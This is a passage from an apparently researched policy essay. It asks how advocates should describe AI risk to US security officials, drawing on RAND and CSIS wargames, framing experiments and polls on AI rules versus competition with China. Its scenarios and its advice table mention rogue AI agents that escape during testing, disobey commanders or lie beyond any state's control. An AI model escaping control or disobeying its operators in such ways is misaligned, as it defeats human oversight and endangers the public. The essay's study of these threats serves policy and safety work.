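Players who thought falling behind China mattered more than any threat to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. This resembles the split between national and humanity securitisation, and it appeared among people who had all heard the same briefing. They had presumably arrived with different beliefs, so the exercise doesn't show that changing an official's beliefs would change their advice. For example, someone who dislikes treaties may play down loss of control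 for that reason.

Belief in a first-mover advantage had a similar effect. The greater the advantage players expected from reaching AGI first, the more seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Players who saw such an advantage also wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allowed. Getting officials' attention by telling them how powerful AGI will be could therefore encourage the same responses.

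The two scenarios can't show how much the description matters, because RAND changed the whole story between them as well as the adversary. A third scenario, about a biological threat, suggests that officials have options besides racing and reaching an understanding with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities such as monitoring the spread of dangerous technology, watching for outbreaks, and better intelligence and counter-intelligence. These are largely defensive, and most would help against any attacker.

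A simulation can be a form of outreach, and whoever writes the scenario has a good deal of influence over which threat the players prepare for. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Washington think tank CSIS, House members from both parties played the American government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The members spent the session practising against China, while RAND's players ended theirs looking for a way to call Beijing.

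No player in these simulations lost a budget or a promotion for recommending cooperation, and no contractors or senators complained to them. Real officials would face that pressure for months, and most of it would favour building more AI. The simulations therefore probably overstate how willing officials would be to cooperate with China, though the players' interest in speeding up AI may be more realistic.

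### Experiments that change the message

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning readers to different versions. The evidence on climate change is discouraging for people who hope that security language will win over sceptics. In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, Teresa Myers and colleagues (2012) gave Americans one of three news articles, which presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make readers feel hopeful. The security article may have backfired by angering people who already doubted or dismissed climate change. Retired generals who spoke out on climate change had hoped to reach much the same group.

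Myers and colleagues measured feelings, however, and a Pentagon planner with bases to protect from floods doesn't need to feel hopeful about it.

The closest experiment on AI dates from 2018, when researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the results. One group read that the United States should stay ahead in AI, a second read that an AI arms race could be dangerous, and a third read an appeal to common humanity. A control group read none of these messages. Everyone then rated two statements, one for investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and one for cooperating with China to avoid an arms race.

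Only the warning about an arms race had much effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. People who read it were also more likely to see the two statements as incompatible, whereas the other groups agreed about equally with both.

These results fit neither side of the dispute over outreach well. The nationalist message didn't noticeably increase support for military AI, which counts a little against Futerman's fear of such language. The appeal to humanity didn't help either. A specific claim about the harm a race could do did work, but this was one effect among several comparisons, so it may be partly due to chance. People had also heard much less about AI in 2018, and a short survey text is a weak intervention compared with a 165-page essay or a year of briefings.

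In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of a representative sample of 2,142 Americans that AI would help the environment and others that it would harm it. The positive message reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. So a short message about AI's benefits can change what people want from government, and officials often hear about its military benefits.

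Making people more worried about AI may not reduce their support for it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports on surveys in nine countries, in which people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use. The researchers had publicly predicted the opposite before they began. One explanation they offer is that people who call AI risky may partly mean that it is important, and therefore something the military should have. If officials think the same way, a vivid warning about superintelligence could persuade them to acquire it. However, the finding is only a correlation, and the surveys didn't test the effect of changing the message.

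The closest thing to a test of a briefing is a Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It surveyed 89 people before and after a talk, discussion and question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

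There was no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk are already unusually worried. Their answers straight afterwards are also weak evidence of what they believed a month later. But if the pattern holds for officials, a first briefing has the most influence on people who are new to AI. That is a reason to reach them early, though a chip company's lobbyist would gain just as much from doing so. Such people are also becoming less common. Gallup found that 68% of American adults called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60% a year earlier.

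### Polls that ask people to choose

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep its rules on data security and AI safety, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China, so it had little reason to want a cautious answer.

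That majority is large, but the choice was fairly easy. The wording combines AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and leaves out the possibility that China might get ahead. The choice was also about keeping rules, which people tend to find more acceptable than making new ones. A respondent could choose rules without wanting anyone to stop a training run.

Polls that mention the risk of falling behind China still find support for AI rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Change Research works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups. A coalition of artists who want protection from AI companies sponsored the survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Both organizations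 had reason to welcome these results, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

Other wordings bring out the competitive side of the same public:

- Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The answer was "extremely" or "very" important for 43%, and "not too" or "not at all" important for 22%.
- RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* used a scale from 0, for unimportant, to 10, for critical to the national interest. Men and older people gave higher ratings.
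- Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats for coordination and six in ten Republicans against.
- Gallup found that support for American AI weapons depended on whether other countries developed them first.

Pew asked about leading without mentioning any downside, and Gallup asked about rules without mentioning a rival, so the two results don't contradict each other. Many Americans seem to want their country to both lead in AI and regulate it, and when they have to choose, they mostly choose rules. The answer about weapons should worry critics of outreach more, because it suggests that people who are reluctant to race can change their minds when they hear that someone else has started. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks,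 poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

People in Washington may respond differently from voters. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that it was an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is one expert's experience, and she thinks the race story does harm. But unlike the polls, her remark describes the people outreach is aimed at.

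Surveys of national security officials are scarce. The September 2026 survey of current and former officials doesn't show which argument persuaded those who feared losing control of AI, or what they would do about it. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly varied how they described the danger to security officials.

### What to say, to whom, and what to ask for

The evidence modestly supports describing the technology as the threat, in concrete terms. An AI agent that no government controls is a better subject for a briefing than the fate of humanity. RAND's players responded to such an agent by seeking cooperation with China, while a general appeal to humanity had no measurable effect in 2018. If China has to come up, as it usually will, the danger of the race is a better topic than who is winning.

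The request matters at least as much, because without prompting, alarmed players proposed better defences and more research rather than limits on AI. An advocate who wants a limit on training has to ask for one and explain why more AI wouldn't solve the problem. Otherwise the official may choose a different remedy.

The table applies this to some of the officials an advocate might meet. The suggestions are inferences, and the last column gives the main reason each could be wrong.

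| Official | Threat to describe | Request | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council staff and diplomats | Agents that no state controls | Rehearse a joint response with China | RAND's players wanted this in the middle of a disaster |
| Cyber defenders | Agents that escape during testing | Fast ways to trace an attack and isolate a data centre | Better defences may make faster development seem safe |
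| Biodefence staff | Anyone making a pathogen with AI | Monitoring, and tests before release | RAND's exercise points to monitoring, but nobody compared other messages |
| Weapons buyers | A system that disobeys its commander | Proof that it works in its intended use | A more reliable system is also more attractive to buy |
| Legislators | Companies that can't control their own agents | Mandatory incident reports, and a threshold for stopping work | Polls don't show that voters would punish inaction |

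The polls are directly useful only for the legislators on this list, since they need votes. Republican legislators may respond better to a rule the United States can adopt alone than to a treaty, given how Republican voters answered the Fox News poll.

Advocates should be most careful with the claim that whoever gets AGI first will dominate everyone else. In the exercises, players who believed something like it were more willing to take risks with China and bypass normal procedures. Some advocates think the claim is true and would feel dishonest leaving it out. They could add in the same briefing that a system able to defeat every rival might also escape its owner's control, but no experiment has shown that officials remember the warning.

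RAND could find out some of this fairly cheaply by running the Robot Insurgency exercise with more officials and choosing at random whether to blame a rogue AI or China in the second half of the exercise, while keeping the damage the same. At the end, it could ask each player privately whether the government should pause the largest training runs.
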